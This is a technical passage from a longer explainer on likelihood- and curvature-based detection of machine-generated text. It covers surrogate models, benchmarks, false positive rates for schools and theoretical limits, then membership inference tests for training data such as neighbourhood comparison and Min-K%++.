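### Prompts the tester cannot see

The central limit theorem also assumes that the tester calculates the same probabilities that the program used to generate the text. These depend on the prompt, so the tester needs the same prompt. Mudireddy and colleagues likewise prove their result for a fixed prompt. A teacher marking an essay usually doesn't know what prompt, if any, was used.

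Suppose a prompt asks for a story about a capybara. Given the prompt, the model may be almost certain to write "capybara" at some point. A tester without the prompt might calculate a probability of 1% for that word and 99% for another. The word's log-probability would then be 4.55 below its expected value, as in the earlier example of an unexpected name. In the 200-token example, three such words would lower the average score from 0 to −2.6, about as much as raising the temperature to 2.

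A hidden prompt can also raise the score. If the prompt is an instruction to use plain, conventional wording, the program will use common words more often than the tester's probabilities predict. The net effect depends on the prompt, so the tester can't correct for it without knowing or guessing the prompt.

This matters for interpreting the Llama-3.2-3B results, because Dubois and colleagues removed the prompts from the saved texts. The prompts were the same under every setting, so removing them can't by itself explain why temperature 1.1 gave such different results from 0.9, but it may have shifted all the scores. Mitchell and colleagues' experiments didn't have this problem, because the prompt stayed in the passage.

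### Learning which log-probabilities matter

Fast-DetectGPT assumes that a higher log-probability is always stronger evidence of machine authorship. *AdaDetectGPT* instead learns from examples how much weight to give to each value. It passes every log-probability through a function w before calculating the score:

score = Σⱼ [w(ℓⱼ) − mean of w over the list at j] / √(Σⱼ variance of w over the list at j)

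If w leaves the values unchanged, the formula is Fast-DetectGPT with one model. The central limit theorem also applies to other functions, because the formula subtracts the function's mean at each position.

The paper illustrates the need for w with an imaginary kingdom whose people use only two tokens, 1 and 0. Impostors always send 1 with probability q, while real citizens send it with an average probability p̄. With unaltered log-probabilities, the average difference between the two groups per token is

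log(q / (1 − q)) × (q − p̄)

If q is close to 0.5, the first factor is close to zero, and the difference almost disappears no matter how differently the citizens behave. If the function instead gives 1 to the likelier token and 0 to the other, the difference is q − p̄, which doesn't disappear just because q is close to 0.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the example less convincing. With q = 0.51 and p̄ = 0.9, the difference is only 0.016 per token, but the standard deviation is only 0.020, and after division the two versions of the score are identical. A learned function can still help by reversing the score's direction. The citizens in this example choose the likelier token more often than the impostors do, so Fast-DetectGPT gives them the higher, more machine-like scores.

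Fast-DetectGPT can miss a difference between human and machine text when there are only three possible tokens. Suppose the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a human writer picks them 58%, 12% and 30% of the time. The average log-probability is −1.03 for both, so Fast-DetectGPT gives both an average score of about 0. A function that counts only the middle token would find about 60 in 200 machine tokens and 24 in 200 human ones, a gap of 5.6 standard deviations.

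AdaDetectGPT builds w from short, smooth curves called B-splines, 16 of them by default. It sets their weights to maximize the gap between the human and machine averages relative to the spread within each group. This requires solving a set of linear equations, which usually takes less than a minute. A language model produces the machine-written examples by rewriting the human ones. Because it trains on these examples, the method is no longer zero-shot, although in the experiments the researchers trained w on two datasets and tested it on a different one.

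When each of five open models scored its own text, the average AUROC rose as follows:

| Dataset | Fast-DetectGPT | AdaDetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Stories | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Fast-DetectGPT's scores are much lower here than in its original paper, and the test design probably explains much of the difference. The researchers gave each model the first 120 tokens of a human text and had it add up to 200 more, so a person wrote more than a third of each "machine" passage. The paper reports improvements of 12.5% to 37%, using the same relative measure as Bao and colleagues, but the absolute gains were between 0.02 and 0.045.

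With surrogate models, the average AUROC on GPT-4o text rose only from 0.957 to 0.959. The gain was larger when the researchers swapped neighbouring words in machine text to confuse the detectors. With GPT-J and GPT-Neo as surrogates, the average AUROC on this text rose from 0.86 to 0.90. Swapped words are often very improbable, and a learned function can limit how much a few of them lower the score.

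### Which errors the guarantees cover

The central limit theorem lets a tester set a threshold without any labelled texts. A tester who wants to miss no more than 5% of the source model's passages flags every score above −1.64, because 5% of the standard bell curve lies below that point. *AdaDetectGPT* proves that the actual miss rate approaches the chosen rate as passages grow longer and their accumulated variance becomes more predictable.

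This guarantee limits how many machine texts escape detection but not how many false accusations occur, which matters more to a student. The paper's bound on the false positive rate depends on how well the best available function separates human from machine text, so the tester can't set it in advance. If human scores also followed a bell curve around 0, a threshold of −1.64 would flag 95% of human texts.

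The guarantee on missed texts also depends on the decoding settings. *AdaDetectGPT* reports that the scores of texts sampled at different temperatures had roughly the same distribution, shifted upward, so the detector would miss fewer of them than the guarantee allows. This can't hold for temperatures above 1, which lower the scores. At temperature 2 in the 200-token example, the same threshold would miss about 84% of the machine passages.

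Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, offer guarantees for both kinds of error in texts of limited length. Their detection test checks whether a particular model A wrote a text by comparing the text's average surprise under A with the average entropy of A's predictions. The difference should be near zero if A wrote the text. If another source wrote it, the difference should be near the gap between the average surprise that A assigns to that source's choices and A's own average entropy. A second test decides which of two known groups of models a text came from, such as an organisation's approved and banned models.

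The paper proves that, for both tests, the probability of either error falls exponentially as the text gets longer, and that for some pairs of models no test could make both probabilities fall faster. If a tester can only draw samples from A, the program can estimate each list of probabilities from repeated draws. In most of the paper's experiments, 1,000 draws per position worked nearly as well as the exact probabilities, but a 200-token text then requires 200,000 draws.

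An exponential bound shrinks much faster with text length than the bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which Mudireddy and colleagues use. In the three-token example, Chebyshev's inequality gives at most a 6.6% chance that the average surprise of a 200-token text differs from the entropy by more than 0.1, and at most a 3.3% chance for 400 tokens. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard exponential bound for martingales, lowers these limits to 1.7% and 0.015%.

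These limits are so low partly because the least likely token in the example still has a probability of 0.2. If probabilities could be as small as one in ten billion, the limit from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality would fall to 5% only after nearly 100,000 tokens. Radvand and colleagues' bound is different but also depends on the logarithm of the smallest probability the models assign to any possible token. So even an exponential guarantee can be too weak to help with a text of ordinary length.

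The tests also require the other source to differ from A by a minimum amount, because a different source can still produce text that scores like A's. The human writer who picks the three tokens in 58%, 12% and 30% of cases has an average surprise that matches A's entropy, so the detection test would measure a difference of about zero, as if A had written the text. The guarantees also assume that the prompt is known, and they define A by the probabilities from which it draws its tokens, so the same model running at a temperature of 0.5 is a different source.

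## How well does it work when the generating model is unknown?

A tester who doesn't know which model wrote a text has to score it with a surrogate model, and the results vary widely. Fast-DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT's text in 2023 with a small open model as the scorer. On a 2026 benchmark of text by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, its AUROC was 0.60, not far above guessing.

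### Why a surrogate can work, and why accuracy drops

Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so they largely agree about which words are likely. Suppose the source model draws a token from the list q, while the surrogate has the list p at the same position. The average contribution to the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's score is then

Σᵥ q(v) log p(v) − Σᵥ p(v) log p(v) = H(p) − H(q) − KL(q‖p)

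where H is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Text therefore scores high when the source concentrates on fewer tokens than the surrogate expects, provided the two models don't disagree too much about which tokens those are. In the table below, the surrogate gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as in the earlier examples.

| Source model's probabilities | Average gain per token | Average score over 200 tokens |
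|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | +0.14 | +5.5 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | −0.11 | −4.4 |

The last two sources have the same entropy. The surrogate detects one easily because it and that source have the same most likely token, but it scores the other's text as if it came from a very unpredictable writer.

Real mismatches are milder but still weaken detection. Guo and colleagues had twelve open models score their own text, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.98. When GPT-J scored text from eleven of those models and from GPT-4 Turbo, the average was 0.86. One of the three datasets differed between the two sets of runs, so the comparison is approximate. The loss also varied by model. AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama but stayed at 0.99 or above for Llama 3.

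Mitchell and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they used GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J to score one another's text. DetectGPT worked best when the source model also scored the text, but GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scorers overall than the larger GPT-J.

### Small surrogates and large ones

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues studied this pattern on a larger scale in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*. They applied DetectGPT's test to Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, using 23 models to score text from 15 generators. Each test pool held 300 human texts and 300 machine continuations of those texts' first 20 tokens.

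The best fully trained all-round scorer was OPT-125M, one of the smallest models in the study. Its AUROC was on average only 0.07 below what the generators achieved on their own text. On text from closed models, it did much better than its larger relative:

| Scoring model | AUROC on GPT-3 text | AUROC on ChatGPT text |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.67 | 0.58 |

GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of only 0.45 on ChatGPT's text. Detection was slightly better when the scoring model came from the same family as the generating model. OPT-6.7B scored 0.91 on its own text, other OPT models scored 0.87 to 0.89 on the same text, and GPT-2 models scored lowest.

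Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the result to large models fitting human writing well. Human passages then also get high likelihoods and high perturbation discrepancies, which makes machine text harder to distinguish. The scorers also tended to give machine text a higher discrepancy than human text only when the generator was at least as large as the scorer, so a small scorer can detect text from a wider range of generators.

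This describes the pattern more than it explains it. Another of their experiments suggests that detection depends on how closely a model fits its training data, as well as on its size. They tested saved copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training. The finished copy was consistently the worst detector, and one from the middle of training was the best. The researchers suggest that a partly trained model has a smoother likelihood surface, so text from other models more often scores like its own.

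### Scoring with a commercial model

*Glimpse* instead uses a large commercial model as the scorer. The paper suggests that Fast-DetectGPT did worse on GPT-4 than on open models because small surrogates predict a large model's choices poorly. Some commercial interfaces return the probability of each token in a submitted text, along with the probabilities of the few most likely alternatives. Fast-DetectGPT needs the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, so Glimpse estimates the missing ones.

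In the earlier "President" example, the three likeliest tokens (0.37, 0.24 and 0.11) leave a probability of 0.28 for all the others. The simplest version of Glimpse assumes that each further probability is a fixed fraction of the one before. With a fraction of 0.718, the further probabilities are 0.079, 0.057, 0.041 and so on, which add up to 0.28. There is no need to identify these tokens, because the mean and variance in Fast-DetectGPT's formula depend only on the probabilities.

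With this estimate, the mean log-probability is −1.90, so "Joe", at −0.99, is 0.91 above it. Spreading the 0.28 evenly over a thousand tokens would give a mean of −3.24, so the mean depends a good deal on the assumed shape. *Glimpse* also tries a curve based on Zipf's law, the usual relation between a word's frequency and its rank, and a small neural network that learns the shape from examples. By default, *Glimpse* uses the five most likely tokens.

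With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC averaged about 0.95 on English text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best open scorer averaged about 0.90, judging by the reported relative improvement. So a larger scorer can be better, contrary to the 2023 finding about small models. The 2023 study used a different score, and its largest scorers were plain text-continuation models, whereas GPT-3.5 was trained similarly to the chat models whose text it was detecting. A company's model can be used as the scorer only if the company reveals the probabilities the model assigns to submitted text.

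Researchers can also adjust an open surrogate to imitate the source model. *kNNProxy* (2026) reports that every adjustment method tested improved Fast-DetectGPT on closed models. For Binoculars, the paper's own method raised an AUROC from 0.974 to about 0.99, but an earlier method, DALD, lowered it to 0.866.

### RAID: eleven generators and a fixed false positive rate

These studies mostly used a few hundred texts per test and reported AUROC. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shared benchmark of more than six million generated texts, covering 11 generators, eight kinds of English writing and four decoding settings, two of which add a repetition penalty. It set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts and measured the true positive rate, the share of machine texts flagged. The figures below exclude deliberately altered texts.

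| Generator | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 94% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 81% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B, plain version | 58% | 62% |
| MPT 30B, chat version | 57% | 71% |
| MPT 30B, plain version | 45% | 45% |
| All eleven | 74% | 80% |

Models without chat training are harder to detect than their chat versions, which fits the formula above if chat training makes a model concentrate probability on fewer tokens. Detection rates also vary widely around the averages. On news articles, Fast-DetectGPT detected all of GPT-4's texts when GPT-4 always chose the most likely token, but none of MPT's when MPT sampled freely with a repetition penalty.

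The lowest false positive rate Fast-DetectGPT reached in these tests was 0.88%. An arbitrary threshold can produce a much higher rate. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces RAID's figures for Fast-DetectGPT with scores from 0 to 1. The detector flagged 23% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, and still flagged 1.7% at 0.95.

*Luminol-AIDetect* reports much better results for Fast-DetectGPT on the same benchmark, where it missed 4% of machine texts and flagged 1.7% of human ones. Differences in the selected texts and thresholds probably explain most of the gap. A RAID result therefore means little without the details of the test. Bao, Ren and colleagues also report AUROCs ranging from 0.76 to 0.85 for Fast-DetectGPT across six sets of runs on RAID.

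### Newer models and stricter thresholds

RAID's generators date from 2024 or earlier. Guo and colleagues tested detection on scientific abstracts from three newer models, again with GPT-J as the scorer. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.92 for GLM-4.5-Flash, 0.91 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.82 for GPT-5, but only 0.62 on GPT-5's financial answers. The best of the newer detection scores they tested, which focuses on each text's least probable tokens, reached 0.94 on GPT-5's abstracts and 0.77 on its financial answers. Better use of the same probabilities therefore recovers part of the lost performance.

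The least encouraging evidence comes from *FIBER*, co-authored by Guangsheng Bao, the lead developer of Fast-DetectGPT. Its benchmark has 16,000 human texts and 16,000 generated by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

| Kind of text | Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.68 |
| Stories | 0.67 |
| News | 0.54 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.53 |
| All four together | 0.60 |

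The same researchers ran Fast-DetectGPT on the older ChatGPT and GPT-4 texts from its original study and got 0.92, so a faulty installation is unlikely to have caused the drop. The two benchmarks use different generators, prompts and human texts, and the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. At the threshold used for the new benchmark, Fast-DetectGPT caught 30% of the machine texts. Its precision of 0.706 implies that it also flagged about 12.5% of the human texts.

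The original DetectGPT can fail more completely. Wu and colleagues ran it on six chat models' answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC averaged 0.58 and fell to 0.20 for Claude, where human answers usually scored as more machine-like than Claude's. Under a strict limit on false positives, it detected fewer than one machine answer in a thousand. After they smoothed the token scores using patterns learned from GPT-4's text, the average AUROC rose to 0.88.

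In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) examined the strictest threshold, a target false positive rate of 0.1%. Their 600 machine texts came from RAID, and most were deliberately altered. They set the threshold on 3,000 human texts and counted false positives on 7,521 others.

| Scoring models for Fast-DetectGPT | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B pair | 60% | 21 of 7,521 (0.28%) |
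| Gemma-4-12B pair | 0.2% | 14 of 7,521 (0.19%) |

With the newer and larger Gemma models, the detector caught one machine text in 600. The threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the three or so highest-scoring texts among 3,000 human texts, and a model that has memorised a few well-known human passages could raise it above the scores of almost all machine texts. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Fast-DetectGPT with Gemma still caught less than a tenth of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. The result is consistent with the finding that models which fit human text closely make poor surrogates, and it means the detector should be retested whenever its scoring model is upgraded.

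Nominal false positive rates can also be unreliable. In the Falcon result, the actual rate was nearly three times the target, and the false positives were concentrated in certain kinds of writing. For poems and Reddit posts, the data could not rule out a rate above 1%.

### What a 1% false positive rate means for a school

Suppose students at a school hand in 1,000 essays, and the school uses a detector that catches 60% of generated essays and flags 1% of human ones. The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how many essays are generated:

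| Generated essays | Correctly flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flagged essays written by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 62% |
| 50 | 30 | 9.5 | 24% |
| 300 | 180 | 7 | 4% |

If ten essays are generated, most of the accused students are innocent. Even a detector that caught all ten would accuse about as many innocent students as guilty ones. A detector that catches 60% of generated essays would need a false positive rate below 0.07% for nine in ten of its accusations to be correct.

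False flags also add up over time. A student who writes 20 essays a year without AI help has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because people keep their writing habits, so some students would get several false flags and most would get none.

A school would also struggle to confirm the 1% figure. It would need to test about 300 essays known to be written by people, with none flagged, to be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is below 1%. The essays would have to resemble those its students write now. Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of detectors for discipline or punishment.

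### Short texts and mixed authorship

These rates depend heavily on length, because the average score of machine text grows with the square root of its length. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If machine texts of 200 tokens average 3 with the same spread, the detector catches 75% of them. At 50 tokens the average falls to 1.5, and the detector catches only 20%. At 800 tokens it misses almost none. Real scores vary more, but the example shows why a discussion-board comment is much harder to classify than an essay.

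Mixing human and machine text weakens the signal faster than shortening the text does. If a machine wrote a quarter of the tokens and the rest score like human text, the average score in the 200-token example falls from 3 to 0.75. The text would have to be 16 times as long to bring the average back to 3. Scoring each paragraph separately can help if the generated part is continuous, but not if a person has revised sentences throughout.

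Rewriting by a model also lowers AUROC, even when a machine wrote the original. When Guo et al. had GPT-5 reword its own abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.64, and when the much smaller Phi-2 reworded them, it fell to 0.72. Dugan et al. and Cui et al. found that deliberate evasion can lower detection rates further.

A policy may also permit some machine help and forbid the rest. Peer reviewers, for example, may be allowed to polish a review with a language model but not to have the model write it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tests detectors on this problem, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and concludes that such policies can't currently be enforced. A curvature score measures how predictable the wording is, so it can't reveal who supplied the ideas.

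### Other languages and non-native writers

In other languages, the main error is missed machine text. *Luminol-AIDetect* tested Fast-DetectGPT on news articles in 18 languages from a benchmark called MULTITuDE. It flagged about 0.9% of human articles on average, but the share of machine articles it missed varied greatly:

| Language | Machine articles missed |
|---|---|
| English | 2% |
| Romanian | 24% |
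| Spanish | 28% |
| German | 46% |
| Chinese | 68% |
| Arabic | 89% |
| Average of 18 languages | 58% |

The paper attributes the problem to the tokenizer, which breaks non-English words into many small pieces and makes the probabilities less stable. That explains the results for non-Latin scripts better than those for Spanish or German. A simpler explanation is that a surrogate trained mostly on English predicts other languages poorly. Mitchell and colleagues succeeded with German news when a multilingual model both wrote and scored the text, which suggests that the choice of scoring model is a large part of the problem.

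Liang and colleagues found that detectors flag most TOEFL essays, but this may not hold for curvature scores. A learner's simple vocabulary lowers a text's surprise, but it may also lower the entropy at each position, and Fast-DetectGPT subtracts one from the other. This correction is incomplete, because a learner who picks the surrogate's three tokens 68%, 24% and 8% of the time would still average a score of 5.5 over 200 tokens, the same as the easily detected machine source in the first table. Spelling and grammar mistakes would lower the score. RAID can't be used to check the net effect because it groups its human texts by genre, not by the writer's first language. Until someone measures a given curvature detector's false positive rate on learners' essays, a school has no basis for assuming that the correction protects learners.

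### Text from diffusion language models

Unlike most language models, which write from left to right, a diffusion language model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds, and it can hide uncertain choices again and revise them. Because it doesn't sample each token based only on the words before it, the argument that a model's own text has an average curvature score of zero doesn't apply. A surrogate model can still detect the text if it assigns the finished wording a higher likelihood than it assigns, on average, to tokens sampled from its own predictions.

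Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, compared 500 human abstracts with versions generated by LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, and by a conventional Llama model. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 and did not run a curvature test.

| Task | Human original | Llama | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the abstract | 43.0 | 18.4 | 44.6 |
| Write an abstract from the title | 43.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |

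Diffusion text closely mimicked human perplexity only in the rephrased abstracts, though the paper's summary makes the claim without that restriction. LLaDA kept more of the original wording than Llama did, so much of its human-like perplexity may come from the human authors' wording. When it wrote from a title alone, its text was more predictable than Llama's. Both models always produced their likeliest output, so the results may differ in ordinary use. These results give no reason to think diffusion models escape likelihood-based detection in general.

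### Combining curvature with other evidence

Because curvature scores fail in particular circumstances, several 2026 systems combine them with other signals. *FIBER* adds the yes-or-no verdicts of 13 other detectors to the Fast-DetectGPT score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Here the detectors are the students and the texts are the questions. From texts of known authorship, the program learns how likely each pattern of verdicts is for human and for machine writing, then adds up the evidence:

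log-odds = log(prior odds) + log(score's likelihood ratio) + log(verdicts' likelihood ratio)

Suppose half of all texts are machine-generated, and a text has a score that is twice as common among machine texts as among human ones and a pattern of verdicts that is three times as common. The odds that a machine wrote it are then 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. This calculation assumes that the score and the verdicts are independent once we know whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Many of the detectors use similar probabilities from similar models, so the result can be overconfident, and the paper warns that its outputs may not be fully calibrated.

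On the benchmark of newer models, FIBER raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.66 and accuracy from 59% to 62%. It caught 54% of machine texts instead of 30%, but judging by its precision, it also flagged about 30% of human texts instead of 12.5%. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from flagging more texts of both kinds. On the older ChatGPT and GPT-4 texts, FIBER used patterns learned from different data, and its AUROC was 0.89, slightly below the 0.92 of Fast-DetectGPT alone.

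Combining curvature with other signals looks far more successful when the training and test texts are alike. In *NOTAI.AI*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) calculated Fast-DetectGPT's score for each sentence in 40,000 RAID texts. A classifier using only these scores had an AUROC of 0.92. Adding a trained neural detector and 15 measures of style and readability raised it to 0.99. Average sentence curvature influenced the combined verdict most. But the system flagged 5.3% of human texts as machine-generated, and every generator and kind of writing in the test had also appeared in training.

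Cui and colleagues combined Binoculars with a small classifier for each kind of writing. At its nominal threshold, their system detected 55.5% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 8 of the 7,521 human texts, while Fast-DetectGPT detected 60% and wrongly flagged 21. When they loosened their threshold to allow 21 false positives, the two systems' detection rates differed by less than one percentage point. Their system's main advantage was that its threshold was more reliable on new human texts.

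### The theoretical limit

No combination of signals can detect a difference that isn't there. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, apply a standard result about the best possible test between two known distributions. Let P be the distribution of human text and Q that of the model. For a fixed false positive rate, the probability of missing a machine text of n tokens falls roughly as

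exp(−n × KL(P‖Q))

where the divergence is measured per token. It equals the model's average surprise at human text minus the entropy of human text itself. Training a language model lowers this surprise, so a model that predicts human writing better is also harder to detect. If the two distributions were identical, the divergence would be zero and no test could beat guessing.

Longer texts can compensate for a smaller divergence, as long as it isn't zero. With a divergence of 0.05 per token, the formula gives a miss rate of about 0.005% for a 200-token text. With a divergence of 0.01, the rate rises to 14%, and the text would have to be 1,000 tokens long to bring it back to 0.005%. The formula leaves out factors that matter for short texts, so these figures only illustrate how length and divergence trade off.

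The limit applies to a tester who knows both distributions exactly. Nobody has the exact distribution of human writing, and a curvature score reduces each text to one number, which can miss a real difference however long the text is. Companies also don't train chat models purely to imitate human text, and RAID's chat versions were easier to detect than the base models they were built from. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily write more like a human, and testers have to measure how detectable each new model is.

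## Can it tell whether a text was in the training data?

Curvature scores can identify some of the texts used to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small collection, usually in several passes. They work much less well for texts used in pretraining, the first and largest stage, which uses most texts about once. For pretraining texts, the scores do little better than guessing if the comparison texts come from the same source. Text that a model generated can also score high without having been in its training data, so a high score alone doesn't show that a text was used in training.

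Researchers call this task membership inference. Texts in the training data are members, and all others are non-members. An author might want to know whether a company trained a model on her books. A hospital might want to know whether a model could leak its patient records, and a benchmark designer might want to know whether a model's training data included the test questions.

### Comparing a text with its neighbours

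Training raises the probability of each training text's exact wording. It also raises the probability of similar wordings, because the model generalises, but usually by less. Suppose that before training a sentence has a log-likelihood of −60 and its near-copies average −61. If training adds 6 to the sentence and 4 to the near-copies, the perturbation discrepancy rises from 1 to 3. A tester sees only the finished model, so cannot measure this rise, and a sentence that was never in the training data may also have a discrepancy of 3 because its phrasing is idiomatic.

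Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, built a test on this reasoning. It uses the model's loss on a text, which is the text's average surprise per token:

score = loss(x) − (1/n) Σᵢ loss(x̃ᵢ)

The test classifies x as a member if the score is below a threshold. The score is DetectGPT's perturbation discrepancy with the sign reversed, but each neighbour x̃ᵢ differs from the original by a single word, a much smaller change than in DetectGPT's rewrites.

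BERT generates the substitutes. The program leaves the original word in place but randomly blanks out about 70% of the numbers that represent it inside BERT, so that some of the meaning gets through. If the program hid the last word of "The movie was great" completely, BERT might replace it with "bad", which fits the grammar but reverses the meaning. The program then divides each candidate's probability by 1 minus the probability of the original word. If BERT gives the original word 0.6 and a candidate 0.2, the candidate scores 0.5. The 100 highest-scoring swaps from anywhere in the text become the neighbours.

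To test the method, Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 separately on 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets and 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts. They held out an equal number of texts from each source as non-members. The table shows the share of members each test correctly identified while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. A reference model is a second model whose likelihood for the same text serves as a baseline.

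| Test | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 3.50% | 2.08% | 1.06% |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 8.29% | 7.35% | 2.32% |
| Reference model: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.24% | 5.66% | 1.21% |
| Reference model: trained on similar data (better of two) | 4.91% | 6.61% | – |
| Reference model: trained on ideal data | 18.90% | 13.90% | 11.70% |

"Ideal data" means other texts from the same source as the members, which an outsider would rarely have. Without such texts, the neighbourhood comparison was the best test at this threshold. It wasn't always the best by AUROC. On tweets it scored 0.77, while one of the reference models trained on similar data scored 0.81.

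A detection rate of 8.29% is low. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate news summaries were in the training data, the test would correctly flag 83 of them and wrongly flag 990 others, so about 8% of the flagged summaries would be from the training data.

Changing two or three words instead of one roughly halved the detection rate on news, to 4.09% and 4.18%. This makes sense if the signal lies in the exact wording, because further swaps add variation unrelated to training. With five neighbours, the test detected 2.98% of the news members, fewer than plain loss did. With 50 it detected 8.19%, and increasing the number to 100 added almost nothing.

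Mattern and colleagues also retrained the news model with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single training example can affect the model. Detection fell to 1.3–1.5%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the test responds to training on the individual text, not just to some difference between the two halves of the dataset.

### Subtracting a second model's score

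A reference model can supply the missing "before training" value, but it needs suitable data. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) obtained this data from the target model. They prompted the target with short pieces of text and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on its output. The copy learns the general style of the private data without training on the private texts. The method requires the ability to fine-tune the original model.

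For each text, the test compares a quantity called probabilistic variation under the two models. Fu and colleagues define it as the average second derivative of the text's probability over random directions z:

E[zᵀHz] ≈ average of [p(x + z) + p(x − z)] / 2 − p(x)

This value is negative at a peak, so it should be low for memorised texts. The published decision rule instead flags texts with high values, which looks like a sign error.

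Unlike DetectGPT, this method tries to make its edits symmetric so that the slope of the likelihood cancels out. T5 replaces 20% of the tokens. For each replacement, the program starts at the original token in embedding space, moves the same distance in the opposite direction, and takes the nearest token there. This second token may not fit the sentence. Another version avoids the problem by adding random noise to the original embeddings for one edit and subtracting the same noise from them for the other. Of all these tests, this version is the closest to the textbook calculation, because its steps are symmetric and the space is continuous.

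The formula also uses the probability rather than its logarithm. On the earlier bell curve, the second derivative of log p is −1 everywhere, but the second derivative of p, divided by p, is x² − 1. The latter is lowest at the centre and rises towards the edges, so this version of curvature is partly a likelihood test.

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon-7B and LLaMA-7B for up to 10 passes on Wikipedia text and two news datasets. The figures are averages over all twelve pairs of model and dataset.

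| Test | AUROC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.58 | 1.2% |
| DetectGPT | 0.59 | 2.8% |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 0.60 | 3.1% |
| Reference model trained on other data | 0.75 | 13.9% |
| Probabilistic variation with the self-prompted reference | 0.92 | 46.9% |

Most of this improvement comes from the reference model. On GPT-J and LLaMA, the full method averaged 0.92. Replacing the variation with plain likelihood lowered the average only to 0.89, while removing the reference model lowered it to 0.65. Fu and colleagues suggest leaving out the variation when queries are expensive.

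The remaining gain depends on how accurately the program measures curvature, but on LLaMA better measurement raised the AUROC by less than 0.03. Unpaired neighbours gave 0.918, symmetric word swaps 0.930 and symmetric noise 0.944, and the order was the same on all three datasets.

### Scores for pretraining data

A suitable reference model is much harder to obtain for pretraining data, because large collections of web text overlap and companies seldom disclose which ones they use. Researchers have therefore looked for scores they can compute from the target model's token probabilities alone.

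*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely 20% of a text's tokens. The idea is that a text from the training data should contain fewer very surprising tokens. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72 in the paper's own tests, better than plain perplexity.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, replaced the raw log-probabilities with the standardised token scores introduced alongside Fast-DetectGPT, and averaged only the lowest scores. In the earlier three-token example, the possible scores are 0.92, −0.48 and −1.59. If these occur 17, 6 and 2 times in a 25-token text, its Min-K%++ score is −0.92, the average of its five lowest token scores. If they occur 12, 8 and 5 times, the five lowest are all −1.59, so the average is also −1.59.

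Dividing by the standard deviation matters much more here than in Fast-DetectGPT. With LLaMA-13B on a set of Wikipedia texts, raw log-probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.68. Subtracting the mean alone raised it to 0.77, dividing by the standard deviation alone to 0.75, and doing both to 0.85.

Zhang and colleagues justify the score by arguing that training texts lie at or near local maxima of the likelihood. They start from a theorem that relates maximum-likelihood training to another objective, score matching, which minimises the average over the training data of

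½|g|² + tr(H)

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian of the log-likelihood at a training example. Minimising this favours gentle slopes and strongly negative second derivatives, which are the conditions for a peak. On the *Min-K%++* project page, the researchers describe the effect as implicitly minimising the Hessian trace.

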